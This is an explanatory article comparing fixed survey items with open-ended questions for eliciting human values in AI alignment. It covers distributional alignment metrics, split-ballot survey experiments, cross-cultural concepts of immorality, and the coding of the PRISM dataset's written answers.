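# Asking people to state values for AI in their own words instead of through fixed survey items

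## Fixed survey items, open questions and the idea of a common scale

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions and values. Aligning large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, requires some record of what people value. Researchers can collect this record through fixed survey items, where they write the possible answers in advance and respondents tick a box or move a slider. They can also use open-ended elicitation, where people state what they value in their own words and someone has to decide afterwards how to use the answers.

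Many tests use fixed survey items to compare a model's values with a population's. Several projects start with people's own words instead. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from an AI and then rated model responses. Collective Constitutional AI turned statements from the public into training rules. Global Dialogues asks participants open questions and has them evaluate one another's answers. Such methods are meant to let people raise concepts that no questionnaire writer thought of. Those concepts may still be lost, because free text has to be sorted, counted and used in training before it changes a model.

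### How a survey becomes a target for a model

The best-known source of fixed items on values is the World Values Survey, a research programme that began in 1981. By 2020 it had run seven waves of interviews with representative national samples in almost 120 societies. An eighth wave started in January 2024 and should finish this year, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Local organisations interview people face to face, and every country must use the same core questionnaire in translation.

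This survey was designed for people, but it is also attractive for testing language models because, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) explains, it covers abstract and complex topics in a multiple-choice format that makes quantitative comparison easy. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 353 of its questions with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls and published the result as a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. One item asks whether employers should favour a country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce, with options ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement, plus a "don't know".

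To compare a model's answers with a country's, the researchers first calculate the share of respondents in the country who chose each option. They then give the model the same question and options and record the probability it assigns to each option. (A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so a researcher can read off the probabilities of the answer letters A, B and C.) Finally, they compute a distance between these shares and the model's probabilities and average it over all the questions. Distributional alignment means making the spread of a model's answers match the spread of answers in a population, and a small distance counts as success.

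Suppose that 1,000 people answer the jobs question and, to keep the sums short, that they have only three options.

| Option | Population's share | Model's share | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Disagree | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each column of shares with the midpoint column. The calculation multiplies each option's share by the logarithm (here to base 2) of the share divided by the midpoint, then adds the results. For the population this gives 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.45) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.35) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.20), or about 0.244. The same sum for the model gives 0.191. The average of the two, 0.217, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root, 0.466, is the distance. Subtracting the distance from 1 gives a similarity of 0.53, on a scale where 1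 means identical shares and 0 means no overlap. Researchers use both the divergence and its square root, so Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask them to state which one they report and in which base.

This calculation ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", but both would get the same score. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) therefore chose the Wasserstein distance to compare nine models with American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and find the smallest total distance, counted as share multiplied by steps, needed to turn one set of shares into the other. In the jobs example, 0.30 moves one step from "agree" to "neither" and 0.20 moves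 one step from "disagree" to "neither", for a total distance of 0.50. Dividing by the largest possible distance, which is 2, and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.75.

So the same two columns score 0.53 or 0.75, depending on the measure. Both figures are correct, but the Wasserstein figure also assumes that the options are ordered and evenly spaced. Some recent audits report several measures. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on Asian public opinion, uses the Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein and Hellinger measures.

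Real gaps can be much wider than in the invented example. Durmus and colleagues asked a model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, and it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among human respondents, 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Over the whole dataset, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

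Santurkar and colleagues intended their measure for finding groups that models represent badly, and warned against optimising it indiscriminately. Researchers have still gone on to train models on survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) further trained six small open models on World Values Survey responses and had them answer as particular people, such as a female teacher in China. The match with real respondents improved in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the answers differed less between personas from different countries. The models' scores for this difference were between 17 and 32 before the training and below 11 after it, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents.

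The scoring method partly explains the flattening. Zhang and colleagues compare one simulated person's answer with one real person's answer, rather than comparing the shares of people who give each answer. In the jobs example, a model that always answers "agree" matches a randomly chosen respondent 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the population's shares perfectly, drawing each answer at random, matches only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.1² + 0.3²). The flattening is therefore not an objection to distributional alignment itself, but it does show how much results can depend on the scoring formula, even when the questions and respondents stay the same.

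### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) divides pluralistic alignment into three aims, one of which is matching the share of people who give each answer. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective the user specifies. For example, if told to prioritise people with limited mobility, it consistently argues from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 50% of residents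 want broad expansion, the model should favour it half the time.

Fixed items suit distributional pluralism best because it requires data on how often people hold each view, which a questionnaire can provide. Sorensen and colleagues concede that for many open-ended questions it is unknown whether such data exist. An Overton window requires a list of the views people hold, and a questionnaire can supply only the views its writers already had in mind. To build this list, Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking people for responses in their own words, clustering the responses by meaning, and polling again on which clusters are reasonable. Open questions therefore have a place in the theory, although the clustering step already groups differently worded answers together.

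They also tested whether standard alignment training brings models' answer shares closer to those of humans, and found that it mostly moves them further away. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the Jensen-Shannon distance from American respondents rose from 0.43 before this training to 0.56 after it. The test covered only a few models, which are now old, but Santurkar and colleagues had found a change in the same direction in a different set of models.

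### Commensuration, and three meanings of "a common scale"

In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens gave a general account of what happens when people use numbers to compare unlike things, a process they called commensuration. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) follows them in defining it as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". The metric can be a score, a vote share or a reward in machine learning. Mennicken and Espeland add that this kind of measurement depends on classification, because people first have to agree on what they are measuring.

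Rankings of American law schools show why classification matters. In Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021), *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, Espeland recalls that the magazine *U.S. News* applied one formula to every school. Some schools existed to train public-service lawyers or to bring in people whom the profession had marginalised. The formula left out those missions, so the schools lost rank for carrying them out well. The problem began when the magazine treated all law schools as a single category, before it calculated any scores.

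People who object to "a common scale" may have any of three things in mind, and they carry very different commitments.

A *shared list of options* requires only that everyone choose from the same labels, as voters do with the parties on a ballot. An analyst can count the choices without judging whether one party is better than another. The resulting vote share is a common metric for support, but it doesn't measure what each option is worth.

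A *ranking* adds order. If someone puts honesty above kindness and kindness above speed, we know the order of the three values, but not whether the gap between honesty and kindness is larger than the gap between kindness and speed.

A *common unit of value* also measures the size of gains and losses. If honesty and kindness are scored in the same unit, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other, and a computer can maximise the total. Sorensen and colleagues call any rule that merges several objectives into one number a commensurating function, and note that most alignment techniques need one. Philosophers who hold that values are incommensurable deny that such a unit exists, though many of them think people can still compare values in other ways.

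The Jensen-Shannon calculation for the jobs question needs only a shared list of answers, while the Wasserstein calculation also needs an order and a unit within that question. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) goes further and puts different questions into the same unit. The study gave ten personal dilemmas to three commercial models and had two other models score the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). As the local standard, it used World Values Survey items on authority, gender roles, divorce, obedience and religion, and rescaled each country's average to the same range with the formula 1 + 4 × (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest). India's average on the gender item became 2.08, so advice that scored 3.9 counted as 1.82 points too individualist for India.

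Across all the dilemmas, the models scored 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys. The direction of that gap is plausible and fits what Durmus and colleagues found. Its size is meaningful only if one point of survey opinion about women's work equals one point on a judge's scale for career advice, and likewise for divorce and religion. The formula puts both sets of numbers in the same range, but it cannot guarantee that equivalence.

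### The same score for different concepts

Fixed items can also hide disagreement when everyone answers the same question on the same scale. PRISM's participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important eight attributes of an AI were to them. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants were asked in one item whether it is important that a model "produces factual and informative responses".

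Two people, Ana and Ben, might both score truthfulness at 90. Ana means that an AI should follow expert consensus, while Ben means that it should report views that experts reject, because he suspects experts of suppressing them. Any distance computed from their scores is zero, yet they would probably choose opposite answers to a disputed medical question if one relied on official guidance and the other on critics of that guidance.

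If Ben had scored 40, the two would differ in how much weight they give to a shared concept. But both scored 90 and mean different things by the word next to the slider, so they differ in the concept itself, which is a category difference. A finer slider would not help with this.

Ana and Ben are invented, but PRISM's written answers include people like them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read all 1,500 descriptions of how an AI should behave and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, more than twice the share for any other value. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted facts that reflect "the consensus of groups of experts", while others wanted to compare many sources and judge for themselves. Others told the AI to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge", or asked for knowledge even when it is unpopular. An earlier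 cross-national study that they cite found that the meaning of "accessibility" in AI-assisted education also varied. Nigerian participants took it to mean the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

This evidence establishes that category differences exist. It is weaker evidence of how common they are, because most people who asked for truthfulness wrote only a word such as "factual" or "accurate", although the open question gave them room to explain what they meant. The slider can also be repaired. A researcher who has read these answers could write two new items, one on expert consensus and one on unpopular views, that would distinguish Ana's view from Ben's. Fixed items miss distinctions their authors did not foresee, so open answers can help researchers write better ones, even researchers who distrust open answers as measurements.

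### The case for fixed items

The strongest argument for fixed answer options is comparability. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey reached 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and over 50 translations. When a question is repeated in a later wave, countries that took part before reuse their old translations. If the share who agree then moves by ten points, a change of wording is unlikely to be the cause. With free text, the shift could come from how the answers were sorted, because two teams may sort the same answers differently and one team may change how it sorts them over the years.

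Fixed items also take little work to analyse, because nobody has to read written answers. Durmus and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions partly because they allow objective scoring. Experts write the questions and, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, word them to avoid ambiguity, which amateurs who question a chatbot rarely manage.

Researchers can also estimate the sampling error in answers to fixed items. In its fifth wave, the World Values Survey set a minimum of 1,200 completed interviews in most countries. For a simple random sample of that size, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Real samples are more complicated and their margins somewhat wider, but statisticians know how to estimate those too. The margins account for chance differences between samples, but not for misunderstood questions. If half the respondents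 read "factual" as Ben does, a larger sample will only make the misleading average more precise. Durmus and colleagues also caution that surveys built for people have limited validity as tests of a language model.

Set options also remind people of things they care about but would not have thought to mention. The PRISM descriptions average 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" preferences. Only 2% of the writers asked for privacy, but the other 98% may still care about it, and a direct question would show whether they do. The best evidence on how much answers to the two forms differ comes from experiments in which survey researchers ask half of a sample the open form of a question and the other half the closed form.

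### Four stages at which someone fixes the categories

A person's view passes through four stages before it affects a model's behaviour: wording the question, coding the answers, combining them, and training the model. An open question removes one constraint at the first stage, the fixed list of answers, but views can still be forced into fixed categories at any of the four stages.

| Stage | Who usually decides | What to check |
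|---|---|---|
| Wording | Survey designers and their funders | Can a respondent bring in a concept that the question does not name? |
| Coding | Researchers, or a model they instruct | Do two answers that mean different things get different labels? |
| Combining | Whoever picks the formula | Does the result keep disagreement visible, and for which groups? |
| Training | The model's developer | Does the model behave differently because of the distinction? |

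According to its *Survey 2026* outline, the European Values Study, a sister project of the World Values Survey, kept seven traditional domains in its 2026 questionnaire, such as work, family and religion. It added six areas from European Union policy documents, including the rule of law and the welfare state, and so steered respondents toward categories that officials had chosen. The wording of open questions also steers people, though more gently. PRISM's instructions mentioned professional assistance and storytelling as contexts in which an AI might behave differently, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that many participants made that distinction.

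To count free-text answers, researchers code them, which means sorting them into labelled categories listed in a codebook. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adapted an existing codebook based on a psychological theory of basic values. They added codes for human-like behaviour and for relationships with the AI because these kept coming up in the answers. Several of the original values, such as inner harmony and self-respect, matched no one's request. The code "Truthful" collected 729 positive mentions and no negative ones. Ana and Ben would both be counted among the 729, and the frequency table would not show how they differ. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recovered such differences by reading and quoting the answers.

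Aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's answers into one result, and it can hide differences that the coding preserved. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the groups gets each of them badly wrong but still gets the overall share for A right, at 50%. Open answers can be combined with the same arithmetic as questionnaire answers. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) converts responses to open-ended questions into strengths on a shared codebook and compares groups with a distance from the same family as the Wasserstein measure.

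In preference tuning, developers train a model on people's ratings of its responses or choices between them, commonly using a single reward number. Ana's vote for the official answer and Ben's vote for the critics' answer move that number in opposite directions, without any record of their reasons. More elaborate methods learn separate rewards for separate groups, or try to capture the full spread of answers. These methods can preserve distinctions that are present in the data. But Wu and Bodhwani observe that no training method can recover an option that nobody elicited, so developers can't recover a category lost in the wording or the coding.

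## Experiments comparing open and closed questions

Survey researchers compare open and closed questions with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly assign half of a sample to the open question and half to a list of answers. A large gap between the halves must therefore come from the form of the question or from how researchers coded the free answers.

These experiments can't show which form of question gives the right answers. A researcher can check survey answers about hourly pay against payroll records, but no such record exists of what people value. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, therefore treat split ballots as tests of whether two forms of a question give the same results, not of whether either is accurate.

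### What people want from a job

In 1979 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published several experiments comparing open and closed questions. In the first, they asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Half the sample answered in their own words, and half chose from five options on a card. Kalton and Schuman's review gives the results.

| Answer | Chosen from the card | Given in own words |
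|---|---|---|
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (coded "stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% (coded "opportunity for promotion") |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not on the card | 15.4% |
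| Work conditions | not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the people without a card gave an answer that none of the card's five options covered, compared with only 1% of the people who had the card. The closed form did not show that so many people cared about pleasant work or good conditions.

Part of the biggest gap may come from the coders' decision to treat "stimulating work" as equivalent to "a feeling of accomplishment". If they had also counted answers about satisfaction or enjoyable work, the figure for the open question would have been 53.7%, close to the 59.1% on the card. Regrouping answers would not explain the gap for advancement, because "promotion" and "advancement" mean nearly the same thing. The card seems to have prompted people to choose advancement when they would rarely have mentioned it themselves.

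Schuman and Presser then tried to bring the results of the open and closed forms closer together by writing a new list based on the free answers from the first experiment. They ran the comparison twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the free answers, and the two forms still gave different percentages for the five categories they shared.

The form of the question also changed the differences between groups. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but this difference disappeared in the free answers. In the two later experiments, better-educated people were less likely to choose job security from the list, while the free answers showed no clear link with education. Schuman and Presser had some indirect evidence that the closed answers were sometimes more valid, provided the list was well made.

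These results matter for distributional alignment because it relies on the raw percentages from opinion questions. Kalton and Schuman report that experienced analysts distrust these percentages because small changes of wording can move them so much. Analysts prefer to compare groups, hoping that the effect of the wording is the same in each group and cancels out. The work-values experiments show that the effect sometimes differs between groups.

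### Errors in both directions

Schuman and Jacqueline Scott ran a sharper test in 1987, using a list of problems that people rarely name. They asked one group an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and only 2.4% mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. The other group heard these four problems read out and could name a different one, but 60% chose one of the four. Public schools were chosen by 32% of this group, compared with 1.2% of the group asked the open question. So an "other" option does little to offset the effect of a list, probably because choosing is easier than remembering and because people take the list as a guide to the kind of answer the interviewer wants.

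Some people will choose an answer even when they have no opinion. In two experiments that Kalton and Schuman describe, interviewers asked about proposed laws that few people, if any, would have heard of, and 30% of respondents gave a view. When the interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer, 10% or fewer gave a view.

Open questions, by contrast, can understate how many people hold a value. In another experiment, Schuman and Presser asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of answers, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% of those who answered freely mentioned it. Probably many of the others also valued independent thought but took it for granted or were thinking of something more concrete.

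Answers to open questions also reflect the news. iMediaEthics' *Polling American Minds* criticizes a CBS News and *New York Times* poll in which 60% of Americans named the economy or jobs as the country's most important problem, a result that anyone following the news might have predicted. The wording may be partly responsible, because a question about "this country today" invites people to think of current national events. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found much more concern about global warming and the environment when they asked about the world's future instead. Both questions were open, so neither included a list that could suggest an answer.

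A third worry is that open questions favour articulate people, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answered the open questions in a set of American political surveys, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the topic rather than unable to answer. In a later experiment, Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, concluded that free answers on balance reflect people's important concerns. But a person can answer every question and still give less detail than someone who is used to writing. This matters for category differences, because a one-word reply rarely shows what the person means. An interviewer can ask a follow-up question, and some projects now use language models to do this.

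Schuman and Presser wrote that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", according to Effortmark's *Book review* of their later book. They also warned that the wording of an open question can limit answers in unintended ways, and they saw no way to discover this except by comparing open and closed forms when developing a new question on values. Few AI projects make this comparison. PRISM, for example, gave the same people both sliders and a free-text question, so it can show how their answers relate but not how each form would have performed alone.

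### What Chinese and Western students call immoral

The split-ballot experiments measure how often people give an answer. Cross-cultural studies can also show whether people in different places use the same concept. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) had about 600 university students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…", which produced 1,259 usable examples. The lead author and several research assistants who spoke English, Cantonese and Mandarin developed 46 categories from the examples. Two of the assistants then sorted the examples, with an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

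Killing was among the ten most common examples in Canada and Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Spitting on the street showed the reverse pattern.

The comparison depends on the translation of one word, so the researchers tested it. They asked 16 bilingual students to translate "immoral" into Chinese, and 15 wrote *bu daode*, the term used in the study. Another 31 had to choose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them picked *bu daode*.

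In a second study, new groups of students labelled each behaviour on a fixed list of 26, taken from the free answers, as "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70% called spitting on the street immoral, compared with 11% of the Western students. Only 42% in Beijing called killing a person immoral, compared with 81% of the Western students. The other 58% in Beijing all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". Buchtel (2023), in *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality*, explains that Chinese participants use "immoral" mainly for behaviour that shows a coarse character, and call violent and harmful behaviour criminal.

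A third study asked Americans and mainland Chinese, including many who were not students, to rate how harmful and how uncivilised each behaviour was. The two groups largely agreed on which behaviours were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80. Among Americans, the share who called a behaviour immoral correlated more strongly with its harmfulness (0.92) than with its incivility (0.75). Among the Chinese participants, this share correlated strongly with incivility (0.83) but only weakly with harmfulness (0.27). The main disagreement was therefore a category difference about what "immoral" means.

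The use of *bu daode* to translate "immoral" doesn't explain the pattern alone, because students in Hong Kong answered the same Chinese question as those in Beijing, and their answers fell between the Beijing and Western ones. Buchtel and colleagues themselves ask whether the two words express the same concept. Whether or not they do, a survey item about what is "immoral" would use this standard translation and collect answers to two different questions, which is a problem for anyone comparing AI systems with those answers.

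Fixed items measured this difference well once the researchers knew what to include. They took the example of spitting from the free answers, and the option "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" let the Beijing students say that killing was wrong without calling it immoral. A questionnaire with only "immoral" and "not wrong" would have forced them to misstate their view.

### What people in 13 countries mean by "culture"

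Google researchers have used open questions to ask people what AI systems should know about their cultures. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. Near the start, before showing people any list, they asked, "What is your understanding of the word culture?" Later they asked which three of 19 social identities, such as nationality, religion or gender, people considered important when thinking about culture. In another open question, they asked which artifacts, practices or other attributes of people's own culture mattered most. The researchers translated the free answers into English with software, had team members review the translations, and grouped the answers into themes they developed while reading them.

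People in every region described culture as a mixture of language, traditions, beliefs and art, but the emphasis varied. Europeans tended to mention music, literature and history. Respondents in Asia often wrote about ancestors and the nation, and those in sub-Saharan Africa about a "total way of life". When people chose from the list of identities, "religion or tradition" came first (48%), followed by family (39%) and nationality (36%).

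Language and art were prominent in the free definitions but are not among the 19 identities, so respondents could choose them only by picking "other". The mismatch is suggestive, but it is not a split-ballot result, because everyone received both questions and the questions asked about different things.

The regional contrasts are also less certain than the size of the survey suggests. Cameroon had only 56 respondents, and everyone in the Nigerian sample was under 35. People in India and Nigeria answered in English, so they had to translate any concept they would have expressed more naturally in Hindi or Yoruba. Van Liemt and colleagues illustrate their themes with quotations instead of counting how often each one appears, so readers can't tell how large the regional differences are.

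The open questions worked best for finding things that AI should leave alone, and they drew answers that a list of social identities would not have produced. More than a fifth of respondents said that some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools. When asked which ones, many named religious symbols and practices. Some Americans named slavery, some Germans named Hitler, and one German wanted no images of people at all because AI produces so many fakes.

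### From free answers to a baseline for models

In a follow-up study, *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) took the answers from nine of the countries to the question about important artifacts and practices. They had a Gemini model sort the answers into 11 facets of culture, such as cuisine, architecture and customs, plus "other". The team took the facets from an existing academic taxonomy and refined them. The share of labels in each facet became the country's "Cultural Importance Vector", a list of percentages used as the standard for judging AI models.

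MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues then asked three older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to describe each country's culture in 425 responses per country. A Gemini model recorded which facets each response mentioned. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well in countries whose cultures are further from that of the United States, while Gemini showed no such trend. All three models mentioned the facets much more evenly than people did. Their errors were also nearly identical, with correlations of about 0.97. The researchers attribute this similarity to a bias in how the industry trains its models.

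The counting method offers a simpler explanation for some of this. The Gemini model had instructions to choose the one category that best described each person's answer. The published examples show several labels per answer, but the percentages fit one label per person. For example, the figure for architecture in Italy is 50.09%, which matches 265 of the 529 Italian respondents. A model's response, however, could count towards all 11 facets at once. A long description of Italy will mention food, art and customs as well as buildings, so it will look evenly spread however well it reflects Italian priorities.

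This would also make the models' errors agree. If each of the three models gave every facet an equal share of about 9%, each would be wrong by the same 41 points on Italian architecture, and their errors over all the facets would correlate perfectly, even if they had written completely different things about Italy. The correlation of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias.

People wrote freely, but their answers were then labelled using a codebook written elsewhere. The researchers checked 258 labelled answers and judged the labels 97% accurate, but this check was designed to catch wrong labels, not missing ones. One Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, visits to family graves, two Buddhist observances and New Year's visits to shrines. The answer received labels for architecture, events, customs and values, but not for religious rituals. An Indian answer about temples and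 gods did receive that label. Many people in Japan may well think of a New Year's shrine visit as a custom and not as religion, but nobody asked this respondent how they saw it.

### A scale built from 1,429 questionnaire items

Other researchers start from existing questionnaires and try to measure one thing well. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, October 2026) presents 13 fixed items on whether users feel that an AI system shares their values. The team began with 1,429 items from earlier studies of how people work with AI. They reworded the items to suit any system and removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, leaving 274. Seven experts then rated each item's relevance, which reduced the list to 106.

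About 600 people in the United States and the United Kingdom then watched or read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a travel assistant, and rated it on all 106 items. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to answer similarly. They kept items that clearly belonged to one group and tested the resulting scale on new participants. Eight of the final items measure "value understanding", for example whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five measure "value manifestation", for example whether it "led me away from what I wanted".

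The resulting scale has strengths that free text lacks. Answers to the items within each group are highly consistent (0.89 and 0.91, where 1 is the maximum). The scores also reflect real failures. A travel assistant that planned a trip to London, Ontario, for someone who wanted to visit London, England, scored almost one standard deviation lower on value manifestation than one that got the city right. Any research team can use the same items and compare its results with other teams' results.

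The scale also avoids part of the problem with PRISM's truthfulness slider, because it never names a value. Ana wants an AI to follow expert consensus and Ben wants it to report claims that experts reject, so each could give top marks to a different assistant. The score shows whether they feel understood, but a developer would still have to ask them what they value.

The procedure favours distinctions that many people make in the same way. Of the 103 items in the factor analysis, the researchers dropped 88 because they did not belong clearly to a single group. Two standard statistical rules suggested six or eight groups, but the researchers settled on two because small groups in a large set of overlapping items are often unstable. This is reasonable for a short questionnaire, though it could discard a distinction that matters a lot to a few people.

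Hegemann and colleagues had defined alignment at the levels of values, goals and preferences, but participants' ratings divided instead between what a system seems to understand and what it does. Answers to fixed items can therefore surprise the researchers who wrote them, but only within the range of ideas the items cover.

### Testing whether an item means the same in every group

Survey researchers have their own test for whether people in different groups understand a set of questions in the same way. They call the property measurement invariance. The test uses several items that are meant to reflect one underlying attitude, and treats each answer as the result of a simple equation:

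answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how strongly the item reflects the attitude. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at the zero point of the scale. Researchers fit this equation in each group and check three conditions in order. *Configural* invariance means the same items belong together in every group. *Metric* invariance means the loadings are also equal, so the same change in attitude shifts answers by the same amount in every group. *Scalar* invariance means the intercepts are equal too, which researchers need before they can safely compare the groups' averages.

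Suppose people in two countries trust experts equally and answer four survey items about it on a scale from 1 to 5. Three items average 3.0 in both countries. The fourth averages 3.0 in the first country but 3.5 in the second, where the translation is milder and so easier to agree with. The test will flag this item because the other three have the same average in both countries. But if all four translations are milder, all four items will average 3.5 in the second country. The test will then flag nothing, and the researchers will report a difference in trust that doesn't exist.

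The invariance test needs several items per attitude, so it can't be used on a single slider such as the one for truthfulness in PRISM. The standard test also requires the researcher to know which groups to compare, and Ana and Ben may belong to different groups even if they live on the same street. Some statistical models can search for unknown groups, but only if someone has written items that distinguish them. Hegemann and colleagues report no invariance test for their scale and suggest that future research validate it in more cultures.

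The study of immorality shows how a questionnaire might pass the test and still mislead. Students in Beijing were less likely than Western students to call killing, stealing and hurting others immoral. If a questionnaire asked only about these acts, the Beijing students might rate every item lower by a similar amount. The gap would then count as a real difference in attitude under the test, and the Beijing students would appear to care less about morality. Researchers couldn't tell from the data that these students put the acts in a different category, because no item mentioned spitting.

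## Written answers in PRISM and how they were coded

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked the same people both fixed and open questions. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants earned £9 an hour and spent an average of 70 minutes on the task.

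In the survey, participants used sliders to show how strongly they agreed that eight attributes of an AI language model are important: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity, creativity, personalisation and fit with the user's values. The researchers recorded each slider's position as a score from 0 to 100 but did not show participants the scores.

The open question asked participants to imagine instructing a model and to write two to five sentences of principles for it to always follow. They could describe "characteristics, personality traits or features", name unwanted behaviour, and say how the model should adapt to different contexts. Kirk and colleagues call these answers "constitutions" because developers can place such a text before every conversation as instructions.

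After the survey, 1,396 of the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* later compared these ratings with what the same people had said they wanted, and found only a partial match.

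The same people used the sliders and wrote the open answers, so a gap between the two can't come from differences between samples, though one question could have influenced answers to the other. Kirk and colleagues describe the open question before the sliders. If participants also saw it first, the sliders' list of attributes cannot have prompted what they wrote.

### Scores and sentences from the same people

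The table below covers seven of the eight attributes. The slider scores come from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and cover the 1,396 people who went on to the conversations. The last column gives the share of all 1,500 participants whose written answer Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded as asking for something similar. The pairings are rough because the sliders and the codes come from different lists.

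| Attribute on the slider | Average score | Standard deviation | Closest code for the text | Share who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 14.3 | Utility | 22% |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 16.2 | Truthful | 49% |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 16.2 | Interpretability | 19% |
| Safety | 80.5 | 25.1 | National Security Family | 21% |
| Diversity | 76.0 | 19.8 | Varied Life Diversity | 10% |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 22.2 | Creativity Curiosity | 9% |
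| Values | 54.2 | 26.3 | none | – |

Helpfulness and factuality got almost the same slider scores, but more than twice as many people wrote about truth as about usefulness. People can give every attribute the top score on the sliders, and 37 of the 1,500 gave all seven the same score. A written answer of two to five sentences has less room, and the coder found about three requests per answer, so the written answers are better evidence of what people put first.

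The written answers are less informative about how many people would support a value if asked. Diversity averaged 76 on the slider, yet only one person in ten mentioned it in writing. Schuman and Presser's question about children showed the same pattern for independent thinking, which many people supported when asked but few brought up themselves. People may also leave out usefulness because it seems too obvious to mention. One column of results measures strength of agreement and the other measures frequency of mention, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

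Safety has a high average score, but its standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is nearly as large as the one for values. A good number of people must therefore have rated safety far lower than the others did. The slider scores don't show why, but some of the written answers offer a reason, which is that the people who wrote them regard safety restrictions as censorship.

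Fit with the user's values ranked last, with an average near the middle of the scale and a spread close to a bell curve. A low score could mean that someone doesn't care whether a model shares their values, or that they object to models having a point of view at all. The written answers suggest that the second attitude is common. One participant wanted responses that matched their religious viewpoints, but 265 people wrote that a model should not take sides or try to influence them.

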